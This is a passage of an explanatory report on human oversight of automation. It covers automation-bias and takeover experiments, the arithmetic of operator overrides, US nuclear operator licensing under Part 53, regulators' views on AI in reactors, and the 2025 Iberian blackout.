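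This is a problem for any company that uses records of what operators checked to prove its oversight, because the records would show that those eleven students had done their job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that when an organisation gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm, they can become scapegoats for failures that began with the design.

When the software was right, though, students who used it diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for those without it. On these figures, the software would still reduce the total number of wrong diagnoses unless it erred on more than about one fault in five, and students would probably have grown warier well before its error rate got that high. But the result is evidence against treating the person as a strong second safeguard. These students missed the software's error 43% of the time, about four times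 the failure rate that HSE's guidance assumes for an operator in a well-designed system.

Professionals make the same kind of mistake. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. One version of the software identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Compared with having no software, pilots did better with either version when it was right and worse when it was wrong. They often followed the software when it was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Errors did more harm in the version that recommended actions.

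### Taking over after a failure

In the last part of the space-capsule experiment, the researchers switched the software off and everyone dealt with six more faults by hand. The students who had carried out the repair steps themselves kept the oxygen level within its range much better than at the start, presumably because they had practised. Those whose software had carried out the steps did slightly worse than at the start. The effect was weak, but it appeared after only two hours with the software.

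*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found something similar with 30 participants, who recovered less well from a failure if the automation had carried out the actions for them. Keeping people active can also help them with their other duties. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested pilots who had to hit targets while doing a separate monitoring task by hand. They responded faster on the monitoring task when the computer found the target and they released the weapon than when the computer did both.

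Endsley and Kiris (1995) had earlier studied people making navigation decisions using software that then failed. They concluded that a medium degree of automation was best because it kept people aware of the situation and better able to take over. This became popular advice, but later evidence has not supported it well. In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees within each experiment and correlated the rankings with people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for working by hand after a breakdown. More automation tended to improve routine work and make takeover worse, and the researchers found no middle level that avoided this trade-off.

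People's performance when taking over seemed to drop sharply when the software went from describing a situation to choosing the response. In six experiments that made this comparison, the correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for takeover. However, the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six, including the space-capsule experiment. The correlations are also based on rankings, which discard the size of an effect, so they don't measure how much worse people became.

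In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), however, people were better at taking over from software that acted unless they vetoed it than from software that only recommended actions. They apparently checked its diagnoses more thoroughly because it was about to act on them. But the two versions put people under different time pressure, and participants improved with practice, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. People who had been awake for more than 20 hours could still manage faults in a simulated process with help from software, and they checked its advice more carefully than rested people did. But they were more likely to do badly if they had to return to manual control.

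Of the 18 pooled experiments, 14 used students, one used air force staff who were new to the task, and only three used experts. The trade-off looked much the same among the experts, but three experiments are too few to show whether experience protects people. A two-day experiment also cannot measure how much skill an operator loses over ten years, which was one of Bainbridge's main concerns.

### Why most overrides can be wrong

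An operator has to catch an automatic system's faulty actions and leave its sound ones alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes monitoring as a signal detection task in which a person collects evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. The person can miss a real fault or react to a false one. When real faults are rare, false ones can easily outnumber them.

In this invented example, a controller takes 100,000 actions, and 1 in 1,000 is faulty. The operator catches 70% of the faulty actions and wrongly overrides 5% of the sound ones.

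- Of 100 faulty actions, the operator overrides 70.
- Of 99,900 sound actions, the operator overrides 4,995.
- The share of overrides that are right is 70 / (70 + 4,995), or about 1.4%.

In general, if *p* is the proportion of faulty actions, *c* the proportion of them that the operator catches and *w* the proportion of sound actions that the operator wrongly overrides, the share is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

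The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes.

| Invented case, per 100,000 actions | Faults caught | Sound actions overridden | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70 of 100 | 4,995 | 1.4% |
| Operator catches every fault | 100 of 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| Operator wrongly overrides only 0.5% of sound actions | 70 of 100 | 500 | 12% |
| Operator is no more skilled but waits for stronger evidence | 34 of 100 | 500 | 6% |
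| Controller errs once in 100 actions | 700 of 1,000 | 4,950 | 12% |
| Operator reviews only actions that an alarm has flagged | 63 of 100 | 50 | 56% |

Detecting more faults hardly changes the share, because nearly all the overrides are of sound actions. Reducing needless overrides helps far more, but an operator who does this only by becoming less willing to override also misses more faults. The fall from 70 to 34 is calculated with the usual model of signal detection, which assumes that the evidence for sound and faulty actions follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width. To catch more faults while making fewer needless overrides, the operator needs better information or more skill at reading it.

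The alarm in the last row flags 90% of faulty actions and 1% of sound ones. It raises the share to 56% because the operator no longer sees most of the sound actions. However, seven more faults are missed because the operator never reviews actions that the alarm doesn't flag. The calculation assumes that the alarm and the operator err independently. If the same faulty sensor misleads both, the result will be worse.

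A more reliable controller makes the operator's record look worse. If only 1 action in 10,000 is faulty, about 0.14% of overrides are right, even though the operator is as skilled as before. Bainbridge noted a related irony, that the most successful automatic systems, whose operators rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Overriding can be worthwhile even when only a small share of overrides are correct. In the original example, the operator makes about 71 needless overrides for each fault caught, so overriding is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than 71 times as much harm as a needless override. That may well be true when an override only slows a pump for a few minutes. It is much less likely for the Maeslant barrier, where a needless closure stops port traffic and can trap river water behind the gates. Managers who look only at the needless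 overrides may press operators to intervene less, and the operators will then probably catch fewer faults.

### Practice, displays and alarms

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impossible, having them practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can include a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures can't cover unforeseen faults either, and companies rely on operators to notice and fill the gaps. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to training and design, arguing that both work only because people adapt what they do, although specialists often treat that variability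 as a flaw to remove.

The takeover experiments give some support to regular practice, since people coped better when they had kept carrying out actions themselves. Practice should also include software failures. In earlier experiments with the space-capsule task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had already seen the software fail checked it more carefully. Using a simulator avoids making the live system fail more often just to keep operators alert, which Bainbridge warned would make them stop trusting it.

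Displays can help operators notice faults that a controller compensates for. Suppose the water tank develops a slow leak, and its controller has the extra term that accumulates past error. The controller opens the valve further to replace the lost water, and the level stays at 2 metres. The valve is normally 40% open, so once the leak exceeds the remaining 60% of its capacity, the level begins to fall. An operator who sees only the level learns of the leak only then, when the controller can no longer compensate. A display that shows the valve's opening beside its usual range and its limit would reveal the problem much earlier. For a learned controller, the display could also show the next planned action and its predicted result.

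The evidence that such displays improve takeover is weak. The researchers who pooled the 18 experiments found no effect of display design, but they had too little data to rule one out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* cautions that explanations and transparency do not guarantee that people understand a system or intervene reliably. In the space-capsule experiment, the students could see the contradictory readings with a few clicks, but eleven who looked at them still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge also objected that operators will not keep watching a display if the controller almost never fails, and that if software can calculate the expected values, it can compare them with the real ones and sound an alarm itself.

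An alarm makes up for poor attention only if it leaves time to act. In one driving simulator study, people reacted to critical events much later when the car drove itself, often only after a collision alarm sounded. Bainbridge would leave a shutdown to the operator when the process can safely wait several minutes. For failures that develop within seconds, as in some reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

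Designers can sometimes give operators the time they need. In the solvent tank, limiting the valve to 50% gives the operator 53 minutes before the trip instead of 12. Designers should also keep the number of alarms low, since a panel full of flashing red lights confuses people, and include a check that the alarms still work. Bainbridge thought rare, urgent events might need "alarms on alarms".

### Teams that test the controller

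An operator who only watches has to wait for a fault that may occur once a year. A team can instead look for faults, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes how this might work in air traffic control. The example involves AI systems that predict aircraft paths, warn of possible collisions and recommend how to avoid them.

Each controller directs aircraft in one sector of airspace and compares the AI system's output with radar, flight records and pilots' reports. The controller can accept a recommendation, change it, reject it or ask someone else to verify it, and can switch off a function that seems unsafe. Supervisors watch several sectors at once and move work between them when one is overloaded. According to the framework, controllers may be too busy to check the system properly, and it may be unclear whether a controller or a supervisor is responsible for stepping in.

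Other people work on the system itself, away from the pressure of live traffic. Experienced controllers keep testing the AI system and gather reports from different sectors to find recurring errors. Safety engineers trace the causes using logs and software that replays incidents. Developers study which recommendations controllers accepted and rejected. Companies with learned control software in chemical plants leave this information out of their announcements. Changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. Compliance staff, separate from those who run the traffic, can demand evidence and suspend a system.

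This is a worked example, not an experiment, so it does not establish how many faults such a team would find. But deliberate testing avoids the problem of rare faults. Suppose the operator from the invented example reviews 1,000 test cases, half of them faulty. With the same skill, the operator makes 350 correct overrides and 25 wrong ones, so 93% of the overrides are right. That would be a badly misleading forecast for normal service, where only 1.4% of the same person's overrides would be right. The test is useful because it measures, from 500 cases of each kind, how often the operator overrides faulty actions (70%) and sound ones (5%). In normal service, with one faulty action in 1,000, the operator would have to review about half a million actions to meet as many faults. However, people who know they are being tested probably pay closer attention than they would at the end of a quiet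 night shift, so a team should mix some test cases into ordinary simulator sessions without warning.

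## Nuclear reactors: licensed operators and plants that may not need them

In a conventional American nuclear plant, automatic equipment can shut down the reactor without human approval, but only people individually licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, may work the controls by hand. Companies are now developing smaller reactors that should stay safe after a failure even if nobody intervenes, and since April 2026 the NRC has had much less demanding rules for the people who run them.

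### Who may do what in a conventional plant

When a reactor's protection system detects a problem, such as excessive pressure in the cooling circuit, it inserts control rods into the core, which stop the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still needs cooling because radioactive material in it keeps producing heat. A reactor that was generating 3,000 megawatts of heat still generates roughly 180 megawatts just after shutdown and 30 megawatts an hour later, which is enough to melt the fuel if nothing cools it. Other automatic systems therefore start pumps and open valves to keep the core under water.

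Under NRC regulations, the operating company may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls, with a few exceptions such as supervised trainees. The licence belongs to the individual (eCFR). The NRC itself administers and grades each candidate's initial examination (NRC, 2026). Candidates must also have carried out at least five operations that alter the chain reaction. Operators must meet medical standards and, under the conditions listed in eCFR, take part in drug and alcohol testing. The licence expires after six years.

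Personal licensing gives the regulator direct authority over the people at the controls, so the regulator can suspend one operator without closing the plant. But operators don't choose the design, the instruments or the training, so their licences don't help much in deciding who is accountable for those.

Operators must normally keep the plant within its licence conditions and its technical specifications, a binding list of operating limits. No list can cover every accident, so the regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets the company depart from them in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would protect people adequately can be immediately apparent. Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator or someone more senior must approve the departure, according to NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition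 or Technical Specification*.

Suppose the specifications forbid pumping river water into the cooling system because it would ruin the equipment, but no other water is left. A senior operator could approve its use without waiting for head office or the regulator. The company must then report the departure to the NRC within an hour. The words "immediately apparent" protect the operator because any later inquiry should judge the choice by what people could see at the time.

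### The first half hour

Permission to improvise is little use to operators who have no time to think, so reactor designers commonly assume that operators do nothing for a set period after an accident begins. Thirty minutes is a common choice, particularly in Europe. The automatic systems must keep the accident under control by themselves for that long. By contrast, the federal guidance applied to the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

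After a reactor shuts down in an accident, its core produces the most heat in the first minutes, when dozens of alarms may sound together and the crew doesn't yet know what has broken. The right responses at this stage, such as starting the emergency pumps, are also the most predictable, so engineers can program them in advance. Human judgement is most valuable hours later, when the next step often depends on facts that nobody could have listed beforehand. For example, a tank may be running dry or a repair may have failed. By then the crew has also had time to check the instruments against one another and phone specialists.

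The thirty-minute period is a convention, however, and a crew may still be confused when it ends. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to need no operator action for 72 hours, using gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling. Operators may still act during a no-action period, so it protects the plant if they do too little at first but not if they do the wrong thing.

### Three Mile Island

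At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped. The turbine and reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to let pressure out of the cooling circuit, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started pumps that injected more water.

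This was the correct response, but less than three minutes later the operators stopped one of the pumps and cut back the flow from the other. Nobody closed off the leaking valve for more than two hours. The core gradually lost its water, and about half of the core melted. Little radioactivity escaped, but the reactor never ran again. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have remained a fairly insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

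The commission did not put all the blame on the crew. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. That level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water towards the open relief valve. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, since they could then lose control of the pressure. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than a hundred alarms went off in the early stages of the accident.

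The operators were in much the same position as the water tank's controller with its stuck sensor. They followed the rule they had learned, using a reading that no longer showed how much water there was. There was some evidence against that reading, including high temperatures in the pipe beyond the relief valve, but the valve had leaked before the accident and the crew was used to high temperatures there. Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, had made the same mistake in 1977 without serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer then asked for clearer instructions, but none reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

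The crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft needed to overrule an automatic system that was acting on a false reading, while the crew at Three Mile Island needed to leave one alone. A general rule to trust either the machine or the person would have been wrong in one of these cases. The crews lacked a way to tell whether they or the automatic system had the better information.

After the accident, the NRC introduced the shift technical advisor, a person with engineering training who helps the crew recognise and diagnose abnormal conditions. The agency's latest rules allow a different approach, a reactor that control room staff cannot easily make unsafe.

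### Part 53 and the self-reliant plant

In 2019, Congress ordered a new licensing framework for advanced reactors. The NRC published it as Part 53 of its regulations on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April, according to Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. Companies may still apply under the older rules.

The older rules prescribe how many licensed operators each shift must have, and a company that wants fewer needs an exemption, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes. Under Part 53 an applicant proposes its own staffing plan and justifies it to the NRC. The plan depends largely on whether the plant qualifies as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria:

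1. The plant meets the NRC's safety limits without relying on human action to deal with an accident.
2. The risk assessment reaches the same result for the whole range of events it covers.
3. An analysis of the functions needed for safety finds none that relies on a person.
4. The safety features keep working despite credible human errors, whether people fail to act or act wrongly, and do not need manual operation when equipment fails.
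5. Defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection, needs no important human action.

The fourth criterion addresses what went wrong at Three Mile Island. A plant would fail it if operators could switch off cooling that the core needs, however long the plant's no-action period.

Small reactors can meet the criteria much more easily. A microreactor generating 10 megawatts of heat would produce about 0.6 megawatts just after shutdown and 0.1 megawatts an hour later. In a suitable design, that heat can escape through the reactor's walls into the surrounding air or ground, without relying on a pump that someone could turn off. This passive cooling, far more than better software, makes an operator unnecessary for safety.

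The NRC followed the same reasoning when it refused a commenter's request to add "digital software/controls" to the fourth criterion's examples of acceptable safety features. It wanted highly robust protection against human error, such as a design's inherent features. Automation can still help a plant qualify, but a high degree of autonomy isn't enough, because the test is whether safety relies on the operator.

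People called "generally licensed reactor operators" still run a self-reliant plant. The regulation itself grants the licence to anyone who completes the approved training and examination and holds the job.

| | Operator at a conventional plant | Generally licensed operator |
|---|---|---|
| How the licence is granted | NRC issues it to a named applicant | Automatically, on qualifying and holding the job |
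| Who gives the initial examination | NRC | The company, under a programme the NRC has approved |
| Medical standards | Yes | None beyond general fitness-for-duty rules |
| Renewal | Every six years | No application needed |
| What the NRC knows | Each licence holder individually | A list of names once a year |

The NRC can suspend individual generally licensed operators, so personal accountability remains, though in a weaker form. The agency estimated that employing them would save about $2 million per facility.

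### Automatic output and distant control rooms

eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows a plant to adjust its output automatically to follow the demand for electricity. An operator, an automated control system, or a protection system set to act earlier than usual must be able to refuse a demand immediately if meeting it could make the plant unsafe. A reactor can therefore change its power all day without anyone approving the changes, although a person who works the controls by hand still needs a licence.

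The proposed version of Part 53 did not specify where operators had to be. Jesse Seymour commented that they might work away from the site, and that some plants would then have no rule ensuring that operators could stop the reactor. The NRC agreed, and licensed operators at every Part 53 plant must now be able to start an immediate shutdown from their location. One person may also hold a licence for several plants in different places, if the same company holds the plants' licences and employs the operator. A remote shutdown command needs a dependable communications link, which an attacker could also exploit, much like the connection between a cloud controller and a chemical plant.

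Operators must also be able to reach someone with engineering expertise, who may be off site. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to requiring a four-year degree for this person, arguing that the training introduced after Three Mile Island was a better foundation. NRC kept the requirement, reasoning that situations can arise that no training or procedure covers, in which someone has to work out what is happening from basic scientific principles. Even for a plant whose safety analysis doesn't rely on human action, the agency wanted a person available in case the analysis had missed something.

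The emergency rule has the same purpose. Part 53 repeats the permission to depart from licence conditions in an emergency, and a generally licensed operator may approve the departure at a self-reliant plant.

### Arguments over the new operators

The Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that favours nuclear power, supports the new category. Its *Part 53* compares the older framework to a vehicle rule that requires four wheels. The older requirements assume a large water-cooled reactor, so a company with a different design has to spend time requesting exemptions. This is a good argument against prescribing the same crew for every plant, but it doesn't establish how carefully the regulator should check the smaller crew.

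The New York State Energy Research and Development Authority thought the NRC had relaxed those checks too far, and wanted generally licensed operators to have licences and medical standards similar to those of other reactor operators. The NRC replied that generally licensed operators have no role in carrying out safety functions, so their health matters less. This reasoning is consistent as long as the safety analysis is complete. But an operator who approves an emergency departure is probably dealing with something the analysis left out, so the case for checking that person's fitness is much stronger than the NRC allowed.

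New York also objected that separate staffing plans would make it harder for states and the public to understand what each plant was allowed to do, and to petition the NRC about it. The agency answered that the plans would be public and similarly organised. People can therefore still get the information, though they will have more to read than a single national rule.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to set a fixed limit on how long a plant must manage without people, warning that few plants would qualify otherwise. It suggested seven days in one comment and 72 hours in another. The NRC called a fixed limit arbitrary and instead requires the plant to reach a defined safe end state with no credited human action, however long that takes. A plant that needs somebody to refill a cooling tank on the fourth day might be very safe, but it still depends on its operators,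 and a 72-hour limit could have let it qualify.

Radiant, a microreactor developer, envisions an unlicensed person choosing among preset operating modes while automation does the rest. The NRC thought this might be allowed if the person did not operate anything that counts as a control and a licensed operator monitored the plant during any action that could affect the chain reaction.

Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies, another reactor developer, complained that the rules focused too much on operators and too little on automation. Yet he also wanted one named person on every shift to have authority over all operations, because he attributed early nuclear accidents partly to the difficulty of managing such complex plants. The NRC considered this too restrictive. Keller's proposal would clearly help with accountability, because an inquiry would know whom to question first. It would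 be most useful where remote operators share control of several reactors.

Another commenter, Tom Gurdziel, wanted a small panel of experts to handle each new type of reactor until it had run for five to seven years. Chemical companies similarly give learned controllers authority in stages. The NRC replied that early discussions with applicants and later inspections could deal with new designs. Five years of operation at one plant would expose many ordinary faults but could not show that serious accidents are rare. By the calculation used for the Yokkaichi controller, five years without an accident would support only the claim that accidents happen no more than once every 20 months on average.

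The deliberation over Part 53 was unusually open. The NRC held dozens of public meetings, received 152 submissions and published a reply to each point. But 73 of the submissions came from two people, Keller and Gurdziel, so the total is a poor measure of how many members of the public took part.

The NRC went further in 2026 when it proposed Part 57, a separate set of rules for microreactors and similar plants. The NRC says the rules include provisions for remote and autonomous operation. The contents listed in Federal Register (2026) include generally licensed operators and separate licensing for plants that still depend on people. According to Power Magazine, the proposal could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors. If a storm or software fault affected many reactors at once, that operator would face the overload that a no-action period is meant to prevent, so each reactor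 would have to be safe without help.

### What nuclear regulators say about AI

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), distinguishes automation, which follows rules written in advance, from autonomy, which can respond to situations it was not programmed to handle. A conventional protection system is automatic in this sense and does not require artificial intelligence. Reactor operators can memorise its logic and readily notice when it malfunctions, which they cannot do with most modern AI systems.

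The regulators classify AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. A tool that helps engineers design a safety system could do serious harm, but people have time to check its output. They may not have time to check the output of an AI system that controls or protects a reactor. If so, the system must either work properly or be backed up by more robust equipment that contains its failures.

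An AI system can affect safety without controlling anything. In the regulators' example, a system analyzes the turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and because each trip may shut down the reactor, the protection system has to act more often. If it has to act twice as often, it will fail twice as often on average, even though it hasn't changed.

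The main obstacle to giving AI a safety function is that no method exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability, according to CNSC, ONR and NRC. Without that probability, engineers can't include the component in a fault tree as they would a pump or a valve. The regulators suggest achieving the necessary reliability by limiting the AI's authority and enforcing those limits with the simplest possible technology. They add that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so severe that a company would find it very hard to justify using AI at all.

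The regulators also warn that operators may second-guess everything an AI system does or, through automation bias, stop checking it. They want designers to decide in advance how the need for human intervention will be noticed, how control passes to the operator, and when it may return to the AI.

The 2024 paper is not official guidance and imposes no requirements. Its three sponsors also reserve the right to disagree, so approval in one country would not bind the others. The NRC has continued mainly with preparatory work. Its *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records a discussion of how existing NRC rules would apply to AI, held to prepare for reviews of future applications. The NRC later announced a sixth workshop in the series.

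In 2024 the three regulators described experience with AI in nuclear safety and security as limited. No commercial power reactor appears to have a learned controller with authority over the reactor itself yet. Part 53 does not clearly rule one out. Its provision on following electricity demand allows "an automated control system" to refuse unsafe requests and does not specify whether engineers must write that system's rules by hand. A company that wanted to use a learned controller for this would have to convince the NRC without an accepted figure for how often the controller fails. The company's best argument would probably be that the reactor stays safe whatever the controller does.

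## The Iberian blackout of 2025 and the review of automatic grid protection

A company that wants to run a reactor has to show the regulator how its controls and protection systems work together. But a power grid has no single design to review, because thousands of companies and households own equipment connected to it, and most of them set their own controls within general rules. On 28 April 2025, automatic equipment in Spain disconnected one group of power plants after another. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within half a minute of the first large disconnection.

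The blackout affected 55 million people, according to the power engineer Bialek (2026) in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*. Restoring the grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. It was Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years and its first caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, convened 49 specialists to investigate, and they published their conclusions in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

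### Voltage and reactive power

Electrical equipment needs a voltage close to its rated value, and too high a voltage can damage it. Spain's main transmission lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Engineers keep the voltage near this value by managing reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. By convention, coils "absorb" reactive power, which lowers the voltage around them, and capacitors "produce" it, which raises the voltage.

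A power line produces a fairly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount proportional to the square of the current it carries. Suppose a line produces 100 units and, at full load, also absorbs 100. At half load it absorbs only 25, and the surplus of 75 units raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines therefore tend towards high voltage. Nearby equipment has to absorb the surplus, because large amounts of reactive power cannot travel far without creating unacceptable differences in voltage.

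In Spain, conventional power stations, such as gas and nuclear plants, did most of the voltage control. Their controllers measure the voltage and respond continuously. Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish high-voltage grid, could also connect shunt reactors, which are large coils unrelated to nuclear reactors. Its staff switched these by hand. In France, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly.

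Wind and solar plants can regulate voltage too, and Portugal uses them for this. Spanish rules instead required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while generating 100 megawatts (MW) would absorb 10 units at 50 MW, whether the voltage was low or dangerously high.

Each plant also has overvoltage protection, which disconnects it when the voltage at some point in its equipment passes a set limit. Disconnecting protects the plant but raises the voltage for neighbouring plants, bringing them closer to their own limits. The voltage rises because the lines that carried the plant's output now carry less and because the plant, if it was absorbing reactive power, stops doing so.

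### From oscillations to collapse

The day was sunny and mild, and wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's generation. Much of this was in the south-west, where few of the conventional plants that regulate voltage were running. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's interim findings, reports that another unit replaced it overnight. In the morning, Red Eléctrica assessed the grid's security and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. This was one of the few important decisions on 28 April that people had hours to consider.

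At 12:03, power, voltage and frequency began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced this oscillation to the electronic controls of a plant in southern Spain. A slower oscillation followed at 12:19, with generators in Spain and Portugal swinging against those in eastern Europe, a pattern grid engineers know well.

Control-room staff in Spain and France responded with measures from a protocol their companies had agreed in advance. They reconnected ten power lines, reduced exports to France, disconnected some shunt reactors and set the direct-current link between the two countries to a constant flow. The oscillations died down, but every measure except the change to the direct-current link also raised the voltage. The reconnected lines took load off the others, lower exports reduced the load further, and fewer reactors were left to absorb reactive power.

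| Time | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:32 | Lines reconnected, exports cut, reactors switched | Control-room staff, by hand |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduced output by about 500 MW; small ones lost another 208 MW | Plant controllers and automatic disconnection, with some causes unknown |
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada lost their connection (355 MW) | Overvoltage protection on a transformer |
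| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnected (727 MW) | Automatic, apparently overvoltage protection |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected (928 MW) | Automatic, mostly for unknown reasons |
| 12:33:19 to 12:33:22 | Customers disconnected in Spain and Portugal | Automatic load shedding |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:24 | Links to Morocco and France disconnected | Automatic protection |

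At 12:32 the main grid was below 420 kV, inside its permitted range, and about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. The rest could have lowered the voltage, but someone had to decide to connect it and then switch it on. Only 27 seconds passed between the disconnection near Granada and the loss of the grid's last link with France. Unlike a nuclear reactor designed to manage the first half hour of an accident without operators, the Spanish grid had reserves that were useful only if people acted almost at once.

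Load shedding, which disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, worked as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, which made the overvoltage worse. Bialek adds that the collapse would have happened even if someone had blocked the load shedding. More inertia, the stored energy of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe, according to passages quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*.

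### Who set the disconnection limits

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spanish rules required plants to stay connected up to 435 kV or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The rules also let the 400 kV grid reach 435 kV for short periods, whereas the usual European ceiling is 420 kV. Red Eléctrica could therefore lawfully run the grid at a voltage at which some plants could lawfully disconnect. The usual ceiling would have kept the grid at least 15 kV below that voltage.

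Owners were responsible for the settings on their own equipment. The panel found that many had set their protection below the required limits, and that some plants disconnected without the short delay that lets a brief spike pass. Neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could see or control most installations below 1 MW, which were mainly rooftop solar panels. Data from two makers of solar inverters showed that these small systems disconnected as the voltage on the main grid rose.

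Whether protection equipment disconnects a plant also depends on where it measures the voltage. Modern Power Systems reports that the main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kV when the first large disconnection occurred, well below any limit in the rules. The protection was measuring the voltage on the other side of a transformer that converts 400 kV to 220 kV. Suppose engineers had set this transformer to deliver 6% more than its nominal ratio. The 417.9 kV on the grid side would then become about 244 kV on the plants' side, enough to trigger protection set at 242 kV, which is 10% above nominal. According to Enlit, the panel found that measuring away from the connection point made disconnections more sensitive to local settings.

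### The problem of many hands

On a grid, Bovens's problem of many hands can remain even when it is known who chose every setting. The effect of one setting depends on all the others, so it might be impossible to divide the responsibility.

A small hypothetical grid has five plants, which the rules require to stay connected below 435 kV. Plant A disconnects at 428 kV, B at 430, C at 433, D at 436 and E at 439, so the first three break the rule. Each disconnection raises the voltage for the remaining plants by 6 kV. The grid is at 425 kV when a small disturbance raises it to 428. Plant A disconnects, which raises the voltage to 434, so B and C disconnect. That raises it to 446, and D and E disconnect too. The table shows what would have happened if some owners had set their plants to disconnect at 436 kV.

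| Owners who correct their setting | Plants that disconnect |
|---|---|
| None | All five |
| A | None |
| B | All five |
| C | All five |
| B and C | A only |

The owners of B and C can each truthfully say that the grid would have collapsed even if its own plant had complied. But if both had complied, the grid would have lost only one plant. The owner of A can point out that its mistake would have been almost harmless if B and C had followed the rule. D and E did follow it and went down anyway. The grid operator could have prevented everything by starting at 420 kV, although it was not obliged to.

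The panel's findings support much of this reading. It identified several factors, none of which would have brought down the grid alone. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, called the blackout a "perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026).

The findings suggest that failings by individual parties contributed to the blackout, as well as the way their actions combined. Many owners used settings that did not meet the requirements. The panel's simulations also indicated that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The grid operator and regulators are responsible for providing for such a reserve. Portugal faced similar conditions but had no voltage problem until the collapse in Spain brought down its grid. Bialek concludes that Spain focused on adding wind and solar plants and paid too little attention to changing how it ran the grid.

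The problem of many hands explains why investigators struggle to trace each plant's contribution, but it is a poor excuse for the people whose job was to oversee the plants' combined effect.

### Red Eléctrica, the generating companies and the government

Within two months of the blackout, those involved had published competing explanations. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that some generators had failed to provide the continuous voltage control that the rules required, and that its own shunt reactors, which work in fixed steps, were no substitute. The panel's data partly support this. Conventional plants had to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time, and several large ones did not. But the rules did not specify how quickly a plant had to respond, and a plant that missed the target lost no money.

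The generating companies replied that Red Eléctrica knew about the voltage problems, according to El Món's *La CNMC sanciona a Naturgy, Iberdrola, Endesa y Repsol por el apagón*. In a statement published by Strategic Energy, industry associations added that the law did not allow renewable plants to take part in voltage control at the time. Their argument is a good defence against the charge that wind and solar plants failed to regulate the voltage, but it does not excuse any plant that disconnected below the required limit.

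The government's committee faulted both Red Eléctrica and some generators. According to El Español's *La CNMC prepara expedientes sancionadores para los posibles responsables del 'gran apagón'* (2026), Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten conventional plants able to regulate voltage, but the number finally running was the lowest of the year and left the grid without enough control capacity. The generators the committee faulted had not absorbed the reactive power expected of them. The government had an interest in the findings, since the state is the largest shareholder in Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company.

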